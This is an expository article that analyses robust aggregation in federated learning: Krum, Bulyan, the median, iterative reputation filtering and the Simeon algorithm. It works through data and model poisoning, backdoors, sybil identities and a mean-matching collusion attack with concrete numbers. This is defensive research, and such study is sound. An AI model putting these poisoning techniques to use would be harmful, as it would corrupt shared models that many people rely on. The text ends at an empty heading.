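# Reputation-based iterative filtering in federated learning, and how far it tolerates arbitrary clients and sybil attacks

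## Federated learning, arbitrary clients and false identities

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties, called clients, hold and do not share. The clients may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy back to a central server, which coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) gave the method its name and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone applications in mind, such as a keyboard that predicts the next word or software that guesses which photos a user will look at again.

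The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot directly tell a well-trained model from a sabotaged one. In iterative filtering, one proposed remedy, the server averages the models it receives, scores each client by how far its model lies from that average, averages again with the scores as weights, and repeats until the values stop changing. Malecki, Paik and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to federated learning in *Simeon* and claimed that it withstands both arbitrary client behaviour and large numbers of fake clients, without a known limit on the number of attackers. The significance of that claim depends on what attackers can do and how well simpler rules already work.

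### One training round

For the purpose of combining models, a model is just a long list of numbers, its parameters. The larger digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 of them. In each round of *federated averaging*, the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client makes a few training passes over its own data, which shifts the parameters, and submits the new list. The server then takes a weighted average, parameter by parameter:

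$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ submits, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the chosen clients. In the original paper, the sum runs over all clients, although only the chosen ones train. The server sends out the result as the next round's starting model.

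Whether averaging neural networks works can depend on where they start training. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, and their average performed badly. When both networks started from the same point and then trained on different data, the average performed better than either network. Federated averaging gives every client the same starting point in each round. This also tends to keep honest clients' models close together, which is why a model's distance from the others gives any indication of whether its client is honest.

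How closely a client's training objective matches the overall objective depends on the data. If all clients' examples are drawn at random from one common pool, the data is IID (independent and identically distributed), and each client's objective equals the overall objective in expectation. Data on real phones is non-IID because, for example, one person types in Welsh and another photographs only dogs, so a client's objective may approximate the overall one very poorly.

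### How one client can move an average anywhere

Take ten clients with equal amounts of data and a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients submit 1.0. The tenth wants the new model to be −5, so it submits −59, and the average comes out as (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove the general case. If the server combines submissions $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, client $n$ can force any result $U$ it likes by sending

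$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

An attacker must know what the other clients sent to reach $U$ exactly, but it can wreck the model without that knowledge by sending enormous values. If the server reduces the attacker's weight, the attacker can compensate by sending larger values. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would need to know which client to exclude. Federated averaging is also vulnerable because clients typically report their own $n_k$, which the server cannot check without seeing their data.

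### Byzantine clients, poisoning and sybils

A *Byzantine* client (the term comes from distributed computing) is one that may do anything, such as send noise, send nothing, or follow the protocol for fifty rounds and then deviate from it. In Blanchard and colleagues' threat model, Byzantine clients also know the server's aggregation rule, see every honest submission and coordinate with one another. The model also covers accidental faults, such as a stalled process. It is useful because a rule that withstands Byzantine clients does not depend on assumptions about the attacker's plan.

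Three assumptions hold throughout: the server is honest and outside the attacker's control, it cannot inspect client data, and it can read each submitted model separately. Papers tend to leave the third implicit. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists that ability only for systems without secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined result. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that plain averaging does not require knowing who sent each model, so clients could submit through an anonymising network such as Tor. Reputation rules out that option because the server must know which client sent each model to score clients from round to round.

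An attacker can alter the training examples and let training proceed as normal, which is called *data poisoning*, or alter the training process or the submitted numbers directly, which is called *model poisoning*. *FedGuard* (2025) uses typical cases of both. Some of its Byzantine clients swap correct labels for wrong ones, and others reverse the sign of every parameter in their updates or replace parameters with random values. Model poisoning is more general, because a model poisoner can submit any update that data poisoning could produce.

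With plain averaging, data poisoning can lower a model's accuracy by more than *XFED* (2026) suggests when it describes such attacks as only minimally effective. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) split a set of handwritten digits over 40 machines and relabelled every digit y as 9 − y on two of them (5%). The test accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, even though the two machines never sent an extreme value.

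Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack is meant to ruin the model or stop training from converging, while a targeted attack is meant to cause one particular error without affecting the rest of the model's performance. The hardest kind for a server to deal with is the *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. The trigger may be artificial, like a few pixels set to fixed values, or it may occur naturally, as when a model labels red cars as frogs. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a server can't detect the backdoor by monitoring accuracy.

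Finally, one attacker may appear as many clients, each of which is called a *sybil*. Raj P V and colleagues class sybil attacks as a form of collusion, which is fair mathematically because a hundred sybils and a hundred conspirators can send the same models. But conspirators have to be recruited or hacked, whereas an attacker can add sybils more easily in the open systems that Malecki and colleagues consider, where clients join and leave freely between rounds and their number has no limit.

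### Three rules that replace the average

By 2018 researchers had proposed several aggregation rules for this setting, and Simeon's designers compared it with three of them. Most of the rules were designed for clients that send gradients (proposed changes to the parameters) instead of whole models, but they work on any list of numbers. Below, n is the number of clients and f is an upper bound on how many are Byzantine.

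**Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, returns one submitted model and discards the rest. For each model, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the model with the lowest sum. (Malecki and colleagues write "highest", which would select the most isolated model.) The sum leaves out remote models because two colluders could defeat a sum over all the models. One would submit a model extremely far from the rest, which shifts the centre of the whole set, and the other would submit the shifted centre. With ten clients and f = 3, each sum has five terms. Three colluders who submit identical models give each other only two zeros, so they still need three honest models close by to score well. The server has to fix f beforehand, and the guarantee holds only for n > 2f + 2. The guarantee also assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from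 one distribution, with a spread that is small relative to the true gradient. The condition on spread gets harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient shrinks.

A subtle attacker can succeed even when the condition on n is met. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a test with ten clients in which Krum selected the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The final model performed well overall but made the error the attacker wanted.

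*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced **Bulyan** to address a weakness of distance-based filtering in high dimensions. If a model has a million parameters and honest models typically differ by 0.01 in each, the distance between two honest models is √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. An attacker can copy an honest model, change a single parameter by 10, a thousand times the normal variation, and look no more distant than anyone else. Bulyan adds a second stage to catch this. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has selected n − 2f models. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest the median and drops the others. The server must again know f, and n must be at least 4f + 3. This leaves at least 2f + 3 models after the first stage, of which at most f are Byzantine, so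 most of the values for every parameter are honest.

The **coordinate-wise median** is the simplest of the three. For each parameter, the server sorts the submitted values and takes the middle one, without needing to know f. As long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, the middle value lies within the range of the honest ones, whatever the others submit. In the relabelled-digits test of Yin and colleagues, the median brought accuracy back to 87.2%. Their theorem requires the Byzantine share, plus some error terms, to stay below one half, and one of those terms grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of machines. For the network of 1.66 million parameters mentioned above, that would require more than six million machines, before counting a logarithmic factor. The case for the median in deep learning is therefore based on experiments.

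Keeping the aggregate within the range of honest values can also be too weak a guarantee. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients propose changes of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine clients propose −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. An honest client sent that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

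| Rule | Must the server know f? | Condition | Most Byzantine clients among 10 | Most among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | no | no Byzantine clients | 0 | 0 |
| Bulyan | yes | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Krum | yes | n > 2f + 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Coordinate-wise median | no | honest majority | 4 | 49 |

These numbers are counts of identities. If there are 90 honest clients, an attacker can end the honest majority by registering 90 sybils, and the aggregation rule cannot make registration harder.

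They also assume that every client takes part in every round, which federated averaging does not require. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) gave up random selection because a random subset may, by chance, contain too many attackers. If 30 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws ten at random, at least half of the ten will be attackers in about one round in seven.

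Non-IID data does more damage. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) observed that all the defences of its time assumed that the workers' parameters were independent draws from one distribution. Li and colleagues later compared eight rules under five attacks and found that every rule did markedly worse on non-IID data, and that some failed even without an attacker. The Welsh speaker's phone sends a model far from the others because it has learned something they have not, and a rule that favours the majority discards it. Attackers also benefit from this difficulty in telling unusual models from malicious ones. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) still list skewed client data among the factors that undermine robust aggregation.

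### Whom to trust

A rule that works from a single round of submissions can guarantee a bounded error only if fewer than half the clients are arbitrary (n > 2f). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They take the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest models, divide it by the honest models' mean squared distance from that average, and define the error as the worst-case value of this ratio. If five of ten clients submit 1 and the other five submit −5, the server receives the same ten numbers whichever half is honest, so it cannot tell whether the honest average is 1 or −5.

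Even when fewer than half the clients are attackers, no rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 for three attackers among ten clients and 2 for four. For a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original, Bareilles and colleagues place the worst-case ratio between 1.3 and 10.2 with three attackers among ten. Attackers in a minority can therefore still shift the result, and they can shift it further when honest clients disagree more.

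If Simeon claims only to work without knowing f, that is useful, but the median already does so. Working without any limit on f is a much stronger claim, and the example of the two halves contradicts it unless the server has other information. Some defences provide this through a few trusted clients, a trusted dataset, or redundant work that lets the server check one client against another. Iterative filtering uses none of these, so the question is whether the server can learn which clients to trust from only the submitted models and perhaps a memory of earlier rounds.

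## Iterative filtering before federated learning: ratings and sensor networks

Before federated learning existed, physicists and applied mathematicians developed iterative filtering for websites that collect ratings, where some raters are careless and others cheat. Engineers later used it to combine readings from cheap sensors. The known attacks on the method also apply to federated learning, and the mathematics carries over directly because a rater who scores a thousand films, a sensor that takes a thousand readings and a client that submits a thousand parameters each supply a list of a thousand numbers.

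### The best weights when reliability is known

Suppose that n thermometers measure the same temperature r. Thermometer i reads $x_i$, with a normally distributed error of mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The errors are independent, and for now the variances are known. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the value of r that makes the actual readings most probable. Their joint probability density is

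$$L(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x_i - r)^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

It peaks where the slope of its logarithm, $\sum_i (x_i - r)/\sigma_i^2$, equals zero. Solving for r gives

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

So each reading gets a weight of one over its variance. The estimate then has a variance of $1/\sum_i (1/\sigma_i^2)$, the smallest possible for an unbiased estimate.

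If two thermometers have a variance of 1 and a third has a variance of 9, the plain average of all three has a variance of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.5 from averaging the two good ones alone. With weights of 1, 1 and 1/9, the variance falls to 0.47, so even a poor source helps a little if it gets the right weight.

### Estimating reliability from the ratings

A rating website doesn't know its raters' variances. In 2006, Laureti, Moret and colleagues, in *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, studied a way to estimate them from the ratings themselves. If each of n raters scores m items, and $x_{il}$ is the score that rater i gives to item l, the procedure is:

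1. Give every rater the same weight.
2. For each item, compute the weighted average $r_l$ of its scores.
3. For each rater, compute the mean squared distance from those averages, $v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_l (x_{il} - r_l)^2$.
4. Set each rater's weight to $v_i^{-\beta}$, with β equal to 1 or 1/2, and return to step 2 until the values settle.

With β = 1, this is the maximum-likelihood formula with the estimate $v_i$ in place of the unknown $\sigma_i^2$. The weights are provably optimal only for known variances, as Laureti and colleagues point out, and the estimates have a built-in error. Each average includes the rater's own scores, so raters who already have a lot of weight look more accurate than they are. If rater i holds a share $f_i$ of the total weight and there are many items, then

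$$v_i \approx (1 - 2f_i)\,\sigma_i^2 + \sum_j f_j^2\,\sigma_j^2.$$

Ten equally good raters with equal weights all appear to have 90% of their true variance. This underestimate does no harm because it is the same for everyone. But if one of the ten holds 90% of the weight, it appears about 160 times as accurate as the others. With β = 1, the tipping point is 80% of the weight. If the rater's share is below that, the weights move back towards equality, but if it is above, the rater gains weight in every round until it has practically all of it.

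Laureti and colleagues also analysed a single cheater who rates honestly except for adding Δ to one item's score. For 100 items and 100 equally good raters with a variance of 1, the cheater has the most influence under β = 1 at Δ ≈ 10, raising the item's average by 0.05, compared with 0.10 under plain averaging. At Δ = 30, the increase is 0.03, compared with 0.30 under plain averaging. With β = 1/2, the influence levels off at about 0.10 instead of falling.

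The turning point for β = 1 is roughly σ√m, because a lie of size Δ about one item adds only Δ²/m to the cheater's mean squared distance. For a model with a million parameters and a normal variation of 0.01, it is 10, the same figure as in the single-parameter attack that motivated Bulyan. At that point the cheater still has about half its normal weight.

### Three weight functions

In *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, de Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007) then looked for a version of the loop that always gives one answer. They objected that an earlier method of this type depended on its starting values and had no guarantee of convergence, and they proposed a weight that falls linearly as the distance grows. Their more general treatment, *Reputation systems and nonnegativity*, allows any positive, decreasing function g(v) as the weight, singles out three such functions,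 and keeps the rest of the loop the same.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. One rater gives a film 0, another gives it 1, and the loop starts from an estimate between the two scores.

| Weight function | Formula | Weight at zero distance | Where the loop settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | $v^{-k}$ (here k = 1) | infinite | at 0 or at 1 |
| Exponential | $e^{-kv}$ | 1 | at 0.5 if k ≤ 2; otherwise at one of two points that approach 0 and 1 as k grows |
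| Affine | $1 - kv$ | 1 | at 0.5, for any k < 1 |

With the reciprocal function, an estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.69, then 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. An estimate stays at 0.5 only if it starts there. With the affine function and k = 0.9, an estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.56, then 0.53, and continues towards 0.5.

This follows from a quantity that de Kerchove and Van Dooren call the energy, $E(r) = \sum_i G(v_i)$, where the slope of G is g. The slope of E is zero exactly where r equals the weighted average computed with the weights that r determines, and these are the points where the loop can stop. Each round moves the estimate in the direction in which E falls most steeply.

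For the affine function, $G(v) = v - kv^2/2$. In the two-rater example, writing s for r − 0.5, the slope of E is

$$4s\left(1 - k\left(\tfrac{3}{4} + s^2\right)\right).$$

Between the two scores, s² is at most 1/4, so the bracket is positive whenever k < 1, and the slope can be zero only at s = 0. The general theorem, which covers any number of raters and items, requires k to be small enough that every rater keeps a positive weight at every average the loop could reach. The loop then has one stopping point and converges to it. A later chapter by the same pair, *A voting system with a fixed point*, attributes this to the energy being convex (curving upwards everywhere). That is slightly too strong, since with k = 0.9 the two-rater energy still has only one minimum but curves downwards near 0 and 1.

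In the chapter's test on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, de Kerchove and Van Dooren added 237 spammers who gave one favourite film a 5 and everything else a 1. The spammers moved the affine filter's scores by an average of 0.16 stars per film, compared with 0.38 for plain averaging. Most raters with a final weight below 0.6 were spammers. De Kerchove D'Exaerde and Van Dooren (2010) emphasise in *Iterative Filtering in Reputation Systems* that the method reduces weights but discards no ratings. It also puts honest people with unusual tastes at a disadvantage, as in the example of the Welsh speaker's phone.

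Even when the estimate is unique, attackers can pull it far from the honest values. Website ratings have a fixed range, but a model parameter may take any value, and larger distances force k to be smaller. Suppose that eight honest sources send 0 and two attackers send −D and −D/2. If the server picks the k that gives the most distant source a weight of exactly zero, the attacker at −D/2 keeps about three quarters of full weight. The estimate settles near −0.044D, which is closer to the honest value than the plain average of −0.15D. However, the error still grows with D, and the attackers can make D as large as they like.

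### Why the reciprocal filter locks on one source

For the reciprocal function with k = 1, the energy is a sum of logarithms, $\sum_i \ln v_i$, which falls to minus infinity wherever the estimate equals one source's values. Every source is therefore an *attractor*, meaning that the loop can converge to that source's values and give all other sources almost no weight.

This can happen without any attacker. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) traces the reciprocal filter on temperatures that eight sensors in an Intel laboratory recorded at three moments. After six rounds, one sensor had a weight of about 6 billion, the next highest weight was 322, and the output was that sensor's three readings. The other seven sensors contributed practically nothing, so the benefit of averaging was lost.

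When each sensor gives only three readings, one sensor can easily fall close to the average by chance. This becomes very unlikely with many independent readings, so equally good sensors stay far below the 80% tipping point. Honest clients with a million parameters are therefore less likely to trigger locking than sensors with three readings, but an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance to trigger it.

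With Laureti and colleagues' other exponent, β = 1/2, the energy is a sum of ordinary distances to the sources, so it never falls to minus infinity. It is lowest at the *geometric median*, the point that minimizes this sum. However, a source's weight is still infinite at zero distance, so an estimate that lands exactly on one source stays there.

### The mean-matching attack

The filter's first estimate is always the plain average because all weights start equal. Rezvani and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. Some colluding sensors report extreme values to shift the average away from the true value. One more colluder calculates the resulting average and reports it. Its distance from the first estimate is then zero, so the filter gives it an enormous weight.

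The calculation is easy for an attacker who can see the other readings. If the last of n sensors reports the average of the other n − 1, its report doesn't change the average, so it also equals the average of all n. Controlling two sensors is enough to do this. If c sensors collude and c − 1 of them report values D below the honest average, the overall average falls by (c − 1)D/(n − 1).

In the published example, seven honest sensors report between 19.45 and 20.42 degrees and average 19.90. Two colluders report 13.2001 and 13.5609. The third colluder reports 18.4546, the average of the other nine sensors. The first reweighting gives it a weight of 625 million, while no honest sensor gets more than 1.01. The estimate stays at 18.4546, and the next reweighting increases the imbalance.

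The result is almost a degree below the lowest honest reading. It equals the plain average, so the attack has removed all of the filter's protection. The median of the same ten readings is 19.67. The affine function, with k set so that the most distant sensor gets zero weight, converges to about 19.64.

The attack depends on the third colluder. In a similar example without it, with two extreme sensors and eight honest ones, the reciprocal filter moved from 18.51 to 19.45 in eight rounds and gave the colluders almost no weight. It then settled on a single honest sensor, although the honest average was 19.79. Larger simulations, with 20 sensors and 400 readings each, showed the same trade-off. Against plain outliers, the reciprocal filter with k = 1 stayed accurate while the affine and square-root versions did not. Against mean-matching, the reciprocal and square-root versions both failed badly,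 and the affine version did better but still much worse than without an attack. A steep weight function removes outliers quickly by concentrating weight on whichever sensors are close to the current estimate.

### A different starting point

Because the attack targets the plain average, Rezvani and colleagues proposed starting the loop from a different estimate. They model each sensor's error as a constant bias $b_i$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's cancels out the true temperature. Over a batch of readings, the mean difference between sensors i and j gives $b_i - b_j$, and the variance of that difference gives $\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2$ if the errors are independent. A least-squares fit turns these pairwise values into a bias and a variance for each sensor, which the maximum-likelihood formula uses to compute a starting estimate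 for the usual loop. In the simulated attacks, the original reciprocal filter converged to the colluder's readings after about five rounds. With the new starting estimate, it ran for about 29 rounds and reached what they call reasonable accuracy.

A better starting point changes which attractor the reciprocal filter reaches, but all the attractors remain. In the ten-sensor example, if the loop starts from the average of the honest sensors, 19.90, it converges to the reading of a single honest sensor, 19.77. For an affine filter that meets the uniqueness condition, the starting point can't affect the final answer.

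Colluders can also exploit the published bias formula. Pairwise differences cancel out any error that all sensors share, so Rezvani and colleagues assume that the biases add up to zero, which they consider reasonable when there are no faults or attacks. The best estimate of each sensor's bias is then its average over time minus the average over all sensors. A colluder that reports the skewed average therefore gets a bias of zero, while the honest sensors appear biased. Subtracting these biases shifts every sensor's average to the skewed average.

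The good simulation results may therefore come more from the method's last stage, a statistical test that identifies and removes colluders. In one simulation, with eight colluders among 20 sensors and the affine function, the error was much larger without that test.

### Credibility Propagation

A year later, the same group replaced the weight function. In *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* (wireless sensor networks), Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2014) based a sensor's weight on how plausible its readings would be if the other sensors had made them. Two of them, Aleksandar Ignjatovic and Elisa Bertino, later worked on Simeon, which uses the same credibility formula.

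Sensor j has an estimated variance $v_j$. If j had produced sensor i's readings, their typical probability density around the current estimate would be

$$L(j,i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v_j}}\; e^{-v_i/(2v_j)}.$$

The credibility of sensor i is the geometric mean of this quantity over all the other sensors:

$$\mathrm{cr}(i) = \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} L(j,i)\Big)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

Credibility falls exponentially with a sensor's own distance $v_i$, at a rate set by the other sensors' variances. (One printed version of the formula omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would give the most distant sensors the most weight.) A sensor's own variance therefore never appears alone in a denominator of its weight, whereas it does in the reciprocal filter. Rezvani and colleagues argue that this prevents locking and that every sensor keeps a non-zero weight. But a non-zero weight can still be negligibly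 small, so their argument needs a closer look before it can support any claim about Simeon.

The algorithm still starts from the plain average, but it now also gives every sensor the same initial variance, equal to the sum of all the sensors' mean squared distances from that average, divided by n − 1. In the ten-sensor example, the two extreme colluders inflate this variance to 7.45, so the first round reweights the sensors only mildly. The table shows how each function would weight the ten readings after the plain average, with the affine k set as before and credibilities scaled so that the mean-matching colluder has 1.

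| Sensor | Reading | Reciprocal weight | Affine weight | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest honest | 19.45 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Highest honest | 20.42 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Extreme colluder | 13.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Extreme colluder | 13.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Mean-matching colluder | 18.45 | 625,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| **New estimate** | | **18.45** | **19.59** | **19.38** |

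The mean-matching colluder still gets the highest credibility, but its advantage over an honest sensor is at most 30%. The seven honest sensors together outweigh it, so the estimate moves most of the way back to 19.90. After that, the sensors have different variances, so the equal start no longer protects the estimate.

The loop repeats until the variances settle, which took 31 rounds on temperatures from 23 weather stations in the Alps. Rezvani and colleagues then apply the maximum-likelihood formula once to get the final average, weighting each sensor by $1/v_i$ instead of by its credibility. This separates good sensors from poor ones more sharply. In a small example with five sensors, the most accurate had 1.4 times the credibility of the least accurate, but 2.3 times its weight in the final average.

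Using one day of the Alpine data, Rezvani and colleagues made a fifth of the sensors report random values between −5 and 5. This moved the estimate by an average of 0.02 degrees with Credibility Propagation, 0.07 with the reciprocal filter, 0.14 with the affine filter and 0.20 with plain averaging. When the malicious sensors instead coordinated, reporting −5 most of the time and +5 at chosen moments, the corresponding shifts were 0.04, 0.11, 0.16 and 1.11 degrees. Under a mean-matching attack on simulated data, Credibility Propagation was almost as accurate as without an attack and more accurate than the affine filter, the only other method compared.

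### The test for colluders

Those results come from a method that also removes suspected colluders, using the test from the 2013 report. After computing the final average, the server subtracts the estimates from each sensor's readings to get that sensor's errors. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how far those errors depart from a normal distribution. The reasoning is that honest errors have many small, independent causes and so look normally distributed, even if a skewed estimate makes an honest sensor appear biased. A colluder's errors should look different because the colluder follows a plan. The server discards every sensor that fails the test and reruns the entire calculation on the rest.

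Rezvani and colleagues write that without this step attackers could still change the results considerably, and they cite as evidence section 5.8 of their report, which measures how well the test classifies sensors. In the simulation, 23 sensors each take 720 readings, one every two minutes for a day. The true temperature follows a sine wave around 20 degrees, and the sensors add normally distributed noise of different strengths. They set the test's significance level at 5% and averaged the results over 100 generated datasets for each setting. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of sensors that the test classifies correctly, precision is the percentage of flagged sensors that are colluders, and recall is the percentage of colluders that it flags.

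| | No attack | Random readings | Promoting attack | Mean-matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.27 | 99.19 | 99.22 | 98.71 |
| Precision | – | 96.24 | 96.44 | 96.35 |
| Recall | – | 100 | 100 | 98.32 |

Without an attack, the test wrongly removes nearly 5% of the sensors, or about one in each batch of 23. This is about the rate expected at a 5% significance level, and losing one honest sensor does little harm.

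Section 5.8 doesn't report the estimation error without the test, so the scores can't show how much of the method's robustness comes from the credibility formula and how much from removing colluders. The 2013 report gives the error with and without the test, but for the older filter, which starts from a different estimate.

The test can also miss colluders whose errors are normally distributed. It subtracts each sensor's average error before checking the shape of the distribution, so a colluder that reports the true temperature minus six degrees, plus some normal noise, will usually pass. The mean-matching colluder will usually pass too if its accomplices do this, because an average of independent normal errors is itself normal. Rezvani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's parameters and adapts to them, but none of their simulated attackers tries to make its errors look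 normal.

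## How Simeon combines client models, step by step

Malecki and colleagues describe Simeon as a direct adaptation of the sensor algorithm that replaces sensors with clients and readings with parameters. It is named after Simeon I of Bulgaria, who campaigned against the Byzantines.

The thermometer analogy is imperfect because a parameter has no true value, as temperature does. An honest client's "error" is its distance from what the other clients learned, which includes the effect of anything unusual about its data. Simeon also describes each client by a single variance, averaged over all parameters, so network layers that vary much more than others dominate the score.

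### One round of aggregation

Let $x_{il}$ be parameter l in client i's model, with n clients and m parameters. The preprint's prose and pseudocode disagree in places, but the procedure they seem to intend is:

1. Take the plain average of the submitted models as the first estimate E.
2. Compute each client's mean squared distance from it, $d_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_l (x_{il} - E_l)^2$. Give every client the same starting variance $v_j$, equal to the average of these distances.
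3. Compute each client's credibility,

$$c_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v_j}}\, e^{-d_i/(2v_j)}\Big)^{1/n}.$$

4. Form a new estimate by averaging the models with the credibilities as weights.
5. Measure every client's distance from the new estimate. This is both its new $d_i$ and its new variance $v_i$.
6. If the estimate has moved by less than ε (root mean square over the parameters), leave the loop. Otherwise, go back to step 3.
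7. Average the models one last time, weighting each by $1/v_i$.

The server can then blend the result with the old global model, but in the tests the result replaced the old model entirely. Malecki and colleagues set ε to $10^{-7}$. In their sybil test, the loop needed about 4 passes per training round before the extra attackers arrived and about 15 afterwards. They attribute Simeon's robustness to sybils to this flexibility in the number of passes. However, ε only determines when the loop stops. It doesn't affect which models the loop moves towards or help the server tell which clients are honest.

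The last step can change the clients' relative weights considerably. Suppose one client's variance equals h, an average defined in the next section, and a second client's variance is ten times as large. The second client's credibility is then about 1% of the first's, but its weight in the final average is 10% of the first's. If its variance is a hundred times as large, its credibility is practically zero, but its final weight is still 1% of the first's. The final average therefore gives a client less relative weight than the loop does if its variance is between one and about 3.5 times h, and more if its variance is higher. Remote models still can't do much damage here, because a model's weight falls with the square of its distance, so its effect on the average shrinks as it moves away.

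### A simpler formula for the weights

The credibility formula looks as if every client assesses every other client, but most of it cancels. The factors $1/\sqrt{2\pi v_j}$ are the same whichever client the server is scoring, so they drop out when the server divides by the sum of the credibilities. The exponents add up to $-\frac{d_i}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_j 1/v_j$. After the first pass, $d_i = v_i$, which leaves

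$$w_i = \frac{e^{-v_i/(2h)}}{\sum_k e^{-v_k/(2h)}}, \qquad h = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/v_j}.$$

Here h is the harmonic mean of the client variances, an average that small values dominate. This form doesn't appear in the preprint, but it is algebraically equivalent to the rule given there. Simeon is an exponential filter like the one de Kerchove and Van Dooren studied, except that it resets the steepness in each pass according to the current variances.

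This means that if every distance doubles, the weights stay the same, so the server doesn't have to know the honest spread in advance or choose a constant to match it. The disadvantage is that one very small variance is enough to make h very small.

The simpler form is also less prone to overflow. With a spread of 0.01 among honest clients, each factor in the original product is about 24, and for 230 clients the product is too large for double-precision arithmetic.

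In each pass, Simeon reads every parameter of every client's model twice, once to average and once to measure distances, so the number of steps grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. Rezvani and colleagues give the same growth rate for Credibility Propagation. With 20 clients and a million parameters, 15 passes take about 600 million steps. Krum compares every pair of models once, which takes about 190 million steps for 20 clients and about 500 billion for 1,000. Simeon would need about 30 billion for 1,000 clients if it still finished in 15 passes.

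### Every model is still an attractor

Malecki and colleagues say that the credibility formula fixes the main flaw in the reciprocal filter. They argue that as a client's variance approaches zero, its credibility first grows and then falls towards zero, so the models "no longer act as attractors".

The simplified formula contradicts this. Suppose the estimate comes very close to client 1's model, so that $v_1$ approaches zero. Since h can't exceed $n v_1$, every other client's factor is at most $e^{-v_i/(2n v_1)}$, which also approaches zero. Client 1's own factor, $e^{-v_1/(2h)}$, stays between 0.61 and 1, so client 1 ends up with practically all the weight. The next estimate then lies even closer to its model, and later estimates stay there.

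The table compares this with the reciprocal filter for ten clients. Nine of them have equal variances and one is closer to the estimate.

| Variance of the nearest client, relative to the others | Weight of each other client relative to the nearest: Simeon | Same, reciprocal filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | $10^{-22}$ | 0.001 |

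Simeon excludes clients less completely than the filter it was meant to improve on, unless one client is exceptionally close to the aggregate. If one client's variance is about 80 times smaller than the others' (so its distance is about nine times smaller), Simeon excludes the others more completely than that filter does. With more clients, that client's variance must be proportionally smaller for this to happen.

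The two-rater example, with scores of 0 and 1, shows both phases. The reciprocal filter moved an estimate of 0.6 almost to 1 in four passes. Under Simeon's weights, the same estimate rises slowly through 0.61, 0.63, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.76, then quickly to 0.91 and 1.

The preprint supports the opposite conclusion with a figure that appears to plot $e^{-0.12/v}/\sqrt{2\pi v}$, which falls to zero as v does. But the variance in the denominator of the credibility formula belongs to the assessing client, so the curve shows how much credibility an assessor with variance v gives another client whose variance is fixed at 0.24. As the assessor's variance approaches zero, the credibility it gives any client at a distance also approaches zero, which is how the other clients lose their weight. The credibility that the nearest client receives doesn't fall. Before the server normalises it, it grows without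 limit, although very slowly.

Rezvani and colleagues' similar claim for Credibility Propagation fails for the same reason. Their formula differs slightly because it leaves each sensor out of its own product. This multiplies sensor i's weight by $v_i^{1/(2(n-1))}$, which penalises a sensor with a tiny variance. With ten sensors, one whose variance is a thousandth of the others' loses about a third of its weight. But the other sensors' weights fall by a factor of more than $10^{20}$, so the loop still locks.

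### The ten temperature readings under Simeon

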